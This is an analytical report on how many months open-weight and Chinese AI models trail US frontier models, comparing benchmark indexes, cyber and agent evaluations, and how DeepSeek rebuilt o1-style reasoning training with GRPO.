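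Axios wrote that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had cut the lag to weeks, overturning the conventional wisdom of six to eight months. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, also reported analysts speaking of weeks. Moonshot AI was more cautious, acknowledging in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3's overall performance "still trails" Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

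The claim of "weeks" is based on Artificial Analysis's index, where K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) converts those dates to a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. It also compares models on the ECI, where K3's preliminary score of 155.5 falls between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March. That gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. When measured between smooth trend lines instead of individual releases, the lag is 2.9 months on Artificial Analysis's index and 6.1 months on the ECI.

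So the same model was about five weeks or five months behind, depending on the index. scaling01 prefers the ECI because Artificial Analysis's index doesn't adjust for each test's difficulty, and 58 per cent of it consists of tests of agents and fairly short coding problems. K3 is strongest in those areas. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, scaling01 counted 30 wins for K3 over Opus 4.8, 19 over GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 over Fable 5. Twelve of the 35 were vision tests, and none was a serious test of mathematics.

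The preliminary ECI rested on few benchmarks and partly on Moonshot's own results, and its 90 per cent interval ran from 153.9 to 158.2. But Epoch's September scores also place K3 about four months behind, and other informed guesses are similar. thezvi put K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and criticised Axios for declaring that the lead was over based on Arena's results alone. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, estimated that the gap had shrunk from a much-debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

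The change was real, but smaller than the headlines suggested. thezvi noted that K3's preliminary score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so a model this good was expected at about that time. The American lead in web design may well have disappeared that July, but the ECI comparison suggests that the US still led overall. Whether K3 owed part of its ability to training on Claude's outputs is disputed.

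scaling01 also estimated how long followers would take to reach the best American model then known. This was Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic had announced in April 2026, and scaling01 put its ECI at 161. The Chinese trend line reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. This is more than twice K3's backward-looking lag, and it assumes that the trend continues.

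### The autumn of 2026 and the direction of the record

Estimates from the last months of 2026 disagree about which way the lag is moving. A Mozilla report put China's open-weight models four months behind (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*), about the same as Epoch's figure from May. In late October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Franzen (2026), *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6 when K3 appeared in July, so the American flagship was at most about three months old when a Chinese model outscored it.

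The lag may still have been three months or more, since another American company may have reached K3.1 Pro's level before GPT-6 Astra came out. The result also comes from the index that had made K3 look three to four months closer to the frontier than the ECI did. A month later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature chips and a crackdown on distillation. No measurement from these months shows a lag that long.

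The lag in months has clearly narrowed since GPT-4, but nearly all of that happened before February 2025. Since then it has risen and fallen with model releases. It was short when DeepSeek-R1 appeared, about eight months by the end of 2025, and four to six months in the summer of 2026. Several measurements show the fall during 2026. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI found open models' lag in cyber ability was six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in 2026. But a half-year of narrowing after a half-year of widening is weak evidence of a trend, and projections from the two indexes differ. Scaling01 calculates that if current rates continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones on Artificial Analysis's index in late 2027 but never on the ECI, where Moonshot gains 13.8 points a year and OpenAI 14.3.

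Measured in capability, the gap has not narrowed since 2024. DeepSeek-V2 took 14 months to match GPT-4, but the frontier had moved so little that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released the same month as DeepSeek-V2, was only about three ECI points ahead. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, was five months behind and six points below the best closed model, and K3 in July was still four or five points below Fable 5. Scores for the older models are the noisiest, so the exact ratio between these gaps means little. thezvi describes the change as "the months are denser now". Choosing the best open model over the best closed one probably meant giving up less capability in May 2024 than it did two years later, even though the lag had fallen by more than half by then.

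## Where followers are further behind than the averages say

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models were on average four to six months behind the frontier in the first five months of 2026. On some kinds of test, they were eight to ten months behind. For anyone choosing a model for a particular job, the lag on similar work matters more than the average.

### Public and held-out tests

Anyone can download the questions in a public benchmark, so they can end up in a model's training data by accident or on purpose. The owners of a held-out test keep its questions private to prevent this. A 2026 study compared open-weight and closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight held-out ones, with nearly all the scores taken from Epoch AI's collection.

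The study took a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model reaching each one and the first open-weight model doing so. DeepSeek-R1, for example, reached several scores 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The researchers discarded a comparison if an untested model would probably have reached the score first, which left about 110 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.7 first decided which comparisons to discard, and the researchers' only changes were to restore some of them.

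Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on held-out tests. The lag on both was shortest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. The two sets of tests don't overlap, so the shared trend is unlikely to come from the quirks of a few benchmarks. These figures predate Kimi K3, so they don't include whatever narrowing took place in the summer of 2026.

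The estimate of eight to ten months is probably somewhat too long. The owner of a held-out test can't send its questions to a host that might keep them. This limits the choice of hosts for an open-weight model and raises the risk that poor hosting lowers its score. Several of the held-out tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath questions, and questions from the ARC-AGI tests have passed through developers' systems. If either kind of exposure helped the closed models, they reached each score too early, which made the measured lag too long.

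The study left out CAISI's own run of DeepSeek V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, which scored 46 per cent, because CAISI's set-up differed from the official one. An official score near that level would have added several comparisons with a lag of about five months, and perhaps one or two with a lag of eight or nine months.

Followers had a clearly longer lag in reasoning than in other subjects, but all three reasoning benchmarks were held-out. Followers may have done badly because they had not seen the questions, or because they are weak at reasoning problems.

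### Short and long cyber tasks

UK AISI has tracked cybersecurity since 2023 with both short and long tasks, which allows another comparison between tests. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave results for two open-weight models. The 70 short tasks each test a specific skill. The easiest are for technically trained people with little security experience, and the hardest are for experts with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task.

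The long test is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and 32 steps that a model must complete in order. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs.

| Follower | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
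| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

UK AISI summarises this as a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The improvement looks real, since GLM-5.2 lagged by four months at every level of difficulty. But GLM-5.2 had caught up only with the frontier of February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had recorded, and UK AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match them.

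Both followers were further behind on the long test. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few networks for the long test. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a security skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

The followers were much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, about 1/45 as much. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model and $1.19 with DeepSeek's. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although UK AISI ran the open-weight models on other companies' machines. Someone could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Claude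 run, but the extra runs help only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually fails.

Followers are not always weakest in cybersecurity. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and found its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, compared with six months overall.

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far below the leaders. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole network in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, a public test of 41 tasks, K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 76 per cent for the leading American models. K3 never reached the test's highest level, which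 the leaders reached on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

These score gaps are large because the leaders improved a great deal between February and July, but the gaps don't imply a long lag. K3 outscored GLM-5.2, which CAISI had found similar to a model from February, so K3 was probably no more than about five months behind in July.

### Different results for GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and its apparent position varied widely by test. Z.ai reported that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a public cybersecurity benchmark. But it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

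Epoch AI's cyber index, which applies the ECI method to about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, is less favorable to followers. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put GLM-5.3 at 160 in October. That was above GPT-5.4 from March (157) but below two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). By then, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led with 171 each. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

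Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes this as a lag of six to seven months. That figure appears to count back from October, when Epoch published the estimate, so it includes the two months since GLM-5.3's launch. Subtracting release dates, as with Kimi K2.6 earlier, gives about four months, because the first closed models to score at least 160 came out in April. Even six to seven months is hardly longer than Epoch's stricter estimate of the overall lag. A separate Lyptus Research study using 291 cyber tasks, reported by The Decoder, put open models 5.7 months behind.

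In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models with similar abilities to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", about five months after its announcement. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent of trials and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has criticised its safeguards, so it has some interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous, but doing so also meant reporting that a rival's free model had nearly caught up with its own.

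GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models by more on longer tests. The security company Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage scenarios, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was behind those of the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

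### Software, furniture and office work

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of tasks a model can handle by how long they take a human expert. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, although the model itself may finish much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

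In METR's preliminary tests, DeepSeek's mid-2025 models performed about as well as the best models of late 2024. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of about 58 minutes, similar to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a little over eight months earlier. The ECI, by comparison, put Kimi seven months behind. GPT-5, released three months before Kimi, had a time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes.

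Kimi K2 Thinking is also the most recent Chinese model in METR's list of updates, which runs to May 2026. METR says it has limited capacity, and that before testing an open-weight model it must find a host that runs the model correctly and keeps no copies of the private tasks. Testing K3 would help, but it might not show how far K3 trails the newest leaders, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

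Followers may be able to make up some of this difference by trying more than once. If a model has probability p of completing a task, and its attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time would have a 51 per cent chance of at least one success in two attempts. *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, one individual's estimate, applies this reasoning to METR's results and calculates that two attempts are enough for most of the Chinese models to match their American rivals. But attempts at the same task are not independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. More attempts don't help on tasks that a model always fails, and on tasks that it sometimes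 completes, someone still has to recognise which attempt worked.

Followers are also further behind on one test of visual reasoning. Epoch AI asks models to spot assembly mistakes, such as a bracket facing the wrong way, in 60 photographs from three furniture builds, as gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026) explains. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and Epoch put open-weight models about seven months behind. At that average pace, seven months equals about 36 percentage points, so a buyer who needed this skill would notice the difference. The test is small, though, so each photograph counts for nearly two points.

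Evidence from real work is scarcer. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and research planning. Each model had one attempt, its own workspace and about the same information as a new employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, but Mantell and Stewart write that open-weight models "struggled even on well-defined tasks".

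That suggests a real difference but doesn't show how long the lag is, since nobody has published results for a series of older closed models on the same tasks. The leading models also weren't good enough to work unsupervised. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met Epoch's standard for employees. For work like this, a buyer may be choosing between two models that both need checking, one of which is much cheaper.

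### Why the lag varies

Poor testing probably explains some of the longer lags. UK AISI thinks its own set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. But poor hosting can't explain all of the lag, because CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind even after checking its set-up.

Training towards known benchmarks is the obvious explanation for the difference between public and held-out test results. A developer can do this by letting test questions into the training data, which makes the score meaningless, or by training the model on similar problems, which teaches a real but perhaps narrow skill. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results fit this explanation, since it came much closer to the leaders on public mathematics tests than on CAISI's private software benchmark. GLM-5.3 led on CyberGym but had weaker results elsewhere,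 as one would expect if Z.ai had concentrated on that test, though the model might just be good at that kind of task.

The cyber results fit this explanation less well. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on UK AISI's own short tasks, no further behind than open-weight models generally were on public tests. ExploitBench is public, yet K3 scored less than half as high as the leaders. Closed developers also practise on tasks that resemble benchmarks, though probably less than open-weight developers do, according to the 17-benchmark study. Benchmark-chasing probably accounts for part of the four-month difference between public and held-out tests, but the study can't show how much.

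It may also explain why other researchers see followers catching up. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic). They find that the time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. They chose well-known benchmarks for each era and acknowledge that developers improve their scores on a successful benchmark until it is saturated. Three eras also allow only two comparisons. Their result can be correct even if the current lag is growing, because the leaders keep improving while followers catch up with an era's first model.

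On long tasks, a small difference in reliability can produce a large difference in results. If all 32 steps of the simulated network were equally hard, a model that got each step right 98.7 per cent of the time would finish about 66 per cent of its runs, while a model that managed 93 per cent would finish about 10 per cent. Those figures are close to the results for the leaders and K3. But errors also compounded for older closed models, so this effect explains a large score gap better than a long lag. For the lag to be longer on long tasks, followers must be further behind in planning, recovering from mistakes or some other skill that the later steps require. UK AISI's results for two models and METR's result for Kimi K2 Thinking suggest that they are, but this is a small sample.

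K3's training data may explain its cyber results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that if Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, the data would have contained little advanced offensive cyber work, because Anthropic blocks such requests. This explanation is plausible for K3 but hard to extend to followers in general, because GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall.

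Followers may also learn less from paying customers. The 17-benchmark study suggests that large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from businesses, which would make the lag in everyday work longer than even held-out tests indicate. The researchers call this speculation, and Epoch's office tasks are about the only direct support for it in this report. Cloutier and colleagues are more optimistic about the newest followers. They say nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that have driven Anthropic's growth. More customers should bring followers more feedback, but less than a closed developer would get from the same amount of use, because companies can run downloaded weights on their own machines without sending anything back to the developer.

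## Rebuilding a breakthrough from published clues: o1 and DeepSeek-R1

The reasoning model is the best-documented case of how a follower spent the time between a frontier release and its own. OpenAI introduced o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days (4.3 months) later. OpenAI published little about its method, but DeepSeek published a great deal, so most of the steps it took to build R1 are known.

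### What OpenAI disclosed and what it hid

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that o1 had been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. The main clue was in two graphs, which showed that o1's score on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, rose steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking about each problem. On their first attempt at each problem, the older GPT-4o solved 9 per cent, o1-preview 45 per cent, and the still unreleased o1 74 per cent.

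OpenAI also said that, through training, the model learned to notice its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when stuck. The announcement included a few sample chains of thought from o1-preview.

The announcement omitted the algorithm, the reward rule, the training data and the model's size. Customers saw only a model-written summary of each chain of thought. OpenAI's reasons for hiding the raw version included user experience, the option of monitoring the model's unaltered thoughts, and "competitive advantage". Raw chains of thought would have been excellent training data for a rival. Competitors therefore knew what to build and that it would work, but had to find out how to build it.

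### The base model

DeepSeek was unusually well prepared. It published its training algorithm in February 2024 and used its two main design ideas in DeepSeek-V2 that May, both before o1-preview appeared. Its next base model, V3, came out in December.

The base model matters because reinforcement learning can only reward right answers that the model already produces sometimes. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, that if the right answer is among a model's 15 or so most likely guesses, training can make it the most likely. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their AIME scores did not improve, and their answers grew longer and more repetitive. The method began to work well with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

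The first design idea, described in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), is the mixture of experts, which lets V3 use only a fraction of its 671 billion parameters on each token. Many of the model's layers contain a large set of small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, along with some shared experts that process every token. Without any adjustment, the router may send nearly all tokens to a few experts and waste the rest. DeepSeek therefore adds a small correction to each expert's score when choosing where to send a token. After each training step, it lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

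The second idea, compressed attention, saves memory. To write each new token, a language model uses stored information about all the earlier ones, which takes up a lot of memory in a long text. V3 stores a compressed version of this information and reconstructs what it needs. This is especially useful for reasoning models, which write at length. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 wrote almost 8,800 tokens of reasoning per problem.

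DeepSeek also did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. Wendy Chang, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, said in UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* that many of these techniques were not new, but combining them successfully was remarkable.

### The training rule

DeepSeek's rule is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and the company introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 16 in R1's case, and each answer receives a reward. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

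advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. On an easier question with 12 right answers, a right answer has an advantage of only 0.58, so the model learns most from rare successes on hard questions. If all 16 are wrong, no answer beats the average and the model learns nothing from the question, which is why a weak base model gets stuck.

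The full rule also limits how far the model can move in one step:

objective = average of min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage) − β × drift

The ratio is the probability of an answer under the model in training, divided by its probability under the version that generated it. Clipping keeps this ratio within set limits, so that raising a good answer's probability past the limit in a single update brings no further benefit. The last term penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty.

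PPO, the usual method before GRPO, trains a second network, about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. This takes a lot of memory, and the reward is hard to predict when the model may later revise its answer. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In DeepSeek's own comparison, PPO did much worse than GRPO with common settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO probably made R1 cheaper and simpler to train, rather than making it possible.

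DeepSeek describes the rest of the process in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to V3's base model, without showing it any worked solutions. It rewarded the model for answers and code that passed automatic checks, and for using the required format. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The answers grew longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. OpenAI had described similar behaviour in September 2024.

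R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model, trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and then applied GRPO. It collected about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting model, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and trained the base model on all of them. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

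### How close R1 came

| Test | o1-preview, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 | R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 44.6% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 1,258 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | – | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | – | 61.7% | 53.3% |
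| SimpleQA (recalling facts) | – | 47.0% | 30.1% |

The o1 scores are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. R1 was far better than o1-preview at mathematics and contest programming, and about as good as the newer o1. It was slightly worse than o1-preview at science, and it answered far fewer factual questions correctly than o1. R1 did best on tasks where a program can check the answer, as expected from its training method.

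R1 solved 75 per cent of the problems on AIME 2025, which took place after its release, so its mathematical ability was not just memory of old exams. On the same exam, o1 solved 80 per cent.

In mathematics, DeepSeek had caught up with o1-preview even sooner. R1-Lite-Preview, an early version, came out in November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. According to DeepSeek's figures, reported in *Reasoning Revealed*, it scored 52.5 per cent on AIME, above o1-preview's 44.6. It beat o1-preview and several other models on three of six reasoning tests.

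### What the cost figures include

Accounts of R1's cost usually quote either $5.6 million, which covers V3's final training, or $294,000, which covers the steps that turned V3's base model into R1. Both figures multiply chip hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and neither is what DeepSeek spent to develop R1.

| Stage | Hours on H800 chips | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
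| V3 later stages | 124,000 | $0.248 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

DeepSeek's V3 report states that its cost figure excludes earlier research and test runs on designs, algorithms and data. The R1 figure also excludes trials with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips. Neither figure covers salaries, and an hourly rental rate does not show what it cost to own the chips. Estimates for the whole V3 project range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

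The narrow claim about V3's final run is believable, though. About 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 2.66 million chip-hours is 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. Epoch AI calculates that this is only about 23 per cent of an H800's top speed with 8-bit numbers, assuming the slower version of the chip. Some people doubted that so little computing could produce so good a model, since Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much and scored well below V3. Epoch attributes this to V3's design improvements, many of which Llama lacked.

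Epoch estimates R1's training compute, including V3, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its figure for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵, which it calls a speculative guess. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the added reinforcement learning took comparatively little compute. R1 may therefore have needed a tenth as much compute as o1, but only the R1 estimate rests on published data. The comparison also covers only the training of the finished models, so it leaves out what OpenAI spent to find out that the approach worked, which DeepSeek learned for free.

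### Why knowing that it works saves time

Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after one showed it was possible. Without such proof, a research group has to divide its people and chips among several ideas, any of which may fail, and it can't tell a bad idea from a good one that needs more work.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a company has ten plausible approaches, one of which works, and testing each takes two months. On average, it finds the right one after 5.5 tests, or 11 months. If a rival's announcement rules out seven of the ten, the average falls to two tests, or four months. The announcement also gives the company a reason to continue after the first failure.

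DeepSeek tried two approaches that failed. It rewarded each step of a solution separately, but steps are hard to define and judge, and a model that judges them can be fooled. It also tried a tree search like the one in AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, but text offers far more possible continuations than a board game. OpenAI's announcement did not rule out either approach, but it gave DeepSeek reason to keep looking for a simpler one.

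An older case from biology shows how much a follower can rebuild from such clues. In late 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months. The team knew the broad design, but DeepMind published the exact architecture and training methods only on the day RoseTTAFold appeared. Epoch estimates from a graph that RoseTTAFold scored 80 on average and AlphaFold 2 scored 90. It also roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much computing. The team got most of AlphaFold 2's performance from the clues, and the missing details probably explain a good part of the ten-point gap.

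Other companies were about as quick as DeepSeek with reasoning models. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, which solved 50 per cent of AIME problems in DeepSeek's tests, in November 2024. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December, Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, and Anthropic followed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Epoch's Anson Ho heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic spent most of its five-month lag turning a working method into a product. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so all these followers look a little faster than they were.

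The number of companies that succeeded also weakens the case that the published clues explain their success. DeepSeek published GRPO seven months before o1-preview, and several companies may already have been close to the same discovery. OpenAI's announcement probably sped them up, but nobody can say by how many months.

Another possible explanation is that DeepSeek copied o1's answers. DeepSeek denies training R1 on OpenAI's reasoning, though it accepts that the web pages in V3's training data contained some text from OpenAI's models. There is decent evidence that the method works without copying. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released the month before o1-preview, and the resulting model scored 22 per cent on AIME, compared with 8 per cent for Alibaba's own finished version. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark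 Paper*, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the R1 paper for Nature, pointed to other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work. He said he could not be completely sure, but that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough on its own.

### DeepSeek's papers as the next set of clues

Later followers had a much easier task than DeepSeek. They could download R1, read its training settings and skip the approaches that had failed for DeepSeek. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, but by 6 February 2025, less than three weeks after the release, Fortune (2025) had reported on open projects to work out the missing parts. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that R1 might in some way have inspired almost all reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025.

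Researchers then published improvements to the method. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a version of GRPO called DAPO, which discards questions where the model's answers are all right or all wrong, since these teach it nothing. The paper also removes the penalty for drift. GRPO was still the standard comparison in October 2026, when *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reported a variant that beat it by six percentage points across five mathematics tests, with nearly the same training time.

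Chinese companies may depend on DeepSeek for more than its training rule. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, from the newsletter AI Proem, reports that people in the industry said in early 2026 that Kimi K2.5 was built on DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5 on V3.2. One said some people at their company believed that months of experiments could achieve less than waiting for DeepSeek's next release. The newsletter presents these claims as unverified. "Built on" probably refers to the design, since Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and so can't simply be V3 with more training. Moonshot also trained K2.5 on roughly 15 trillion further tokens. A reader of the newsletter asked why Kimi and GLM scored higher than DeepSeek if their makers were only waiting for its releases.

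The same people described a less public route. A leading American company might pay a supplier around $10 million for expertly labelled training data, with exclusive use for one or two months. Chinese companies could then buy part of the same data for $1 million to $2 million. If this is common, these exclusivity periods explain some of the months-long lag, but the evidence is off-the-record talk.

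### People who change employers

Papers leave out much of what researchers know, including most failed experiments. A researcher who moves to a rival can save it months of work, even without taking any files. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview with OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen, describes the company as facing "constant recruiting raids".

Companies' published credits make it fairly easy to see whom to approach. OpenAI's list of o1 contributors credits 21 people as foundational to its reasoning research. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, became chief scientist of Meta's new Superintelligence Labs in July 2025. DeepSeek's paper names the people who proposed and refined GRPO. It also marks at least five contributors as having left, but none of the 18 core contributors.

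Staff moves do not clearly favour followers. Researchers have gone from OpenAI to Mistral, but Epoch notes that many people move towards the companies with the most computing power. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what their counterparts at DeepSeek earn, even after adjusting for lower prices in China. Most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay there. AI Proem also heard that rivals had hired key staff from DeepSeek, and some of its contacts blamed this for the delay to DeepSeek's next model.

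### What the leaders take back

Leading labs can also read DeepSeek's papers. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, finds that some of the Chinese companies' design and training advances are now industry standards. Luong credits R1 with helping to make very large mixture-of-experts models popular among open developers, but notes that the idea is older. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported that prominent American developers were also building products on Chinese open models.

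It is hard to tell how much the leaders have borrowed, because closed developers seldom say which methods they use. But they have received more detail than they gave. OpenAI published a graph and a general description of o1, while DeepSeek published formulas, settings and a working model for R1. A leader with more chips can apply the same improvement to a larger model, so a follower that publishes its best ideas may gain users and a good reputation without getting closer to the frontier.

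### What copying does not save

Even a follower with a full description has to test whether a method works with its own data, chips and base model. Like the leaders, MiniMax and Z.ai spent most of their R&D compute budgets on experiments and other development work, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. If they could copy reliably from papers and announcements, they would have little reason to spend so much on anything but final training runs.

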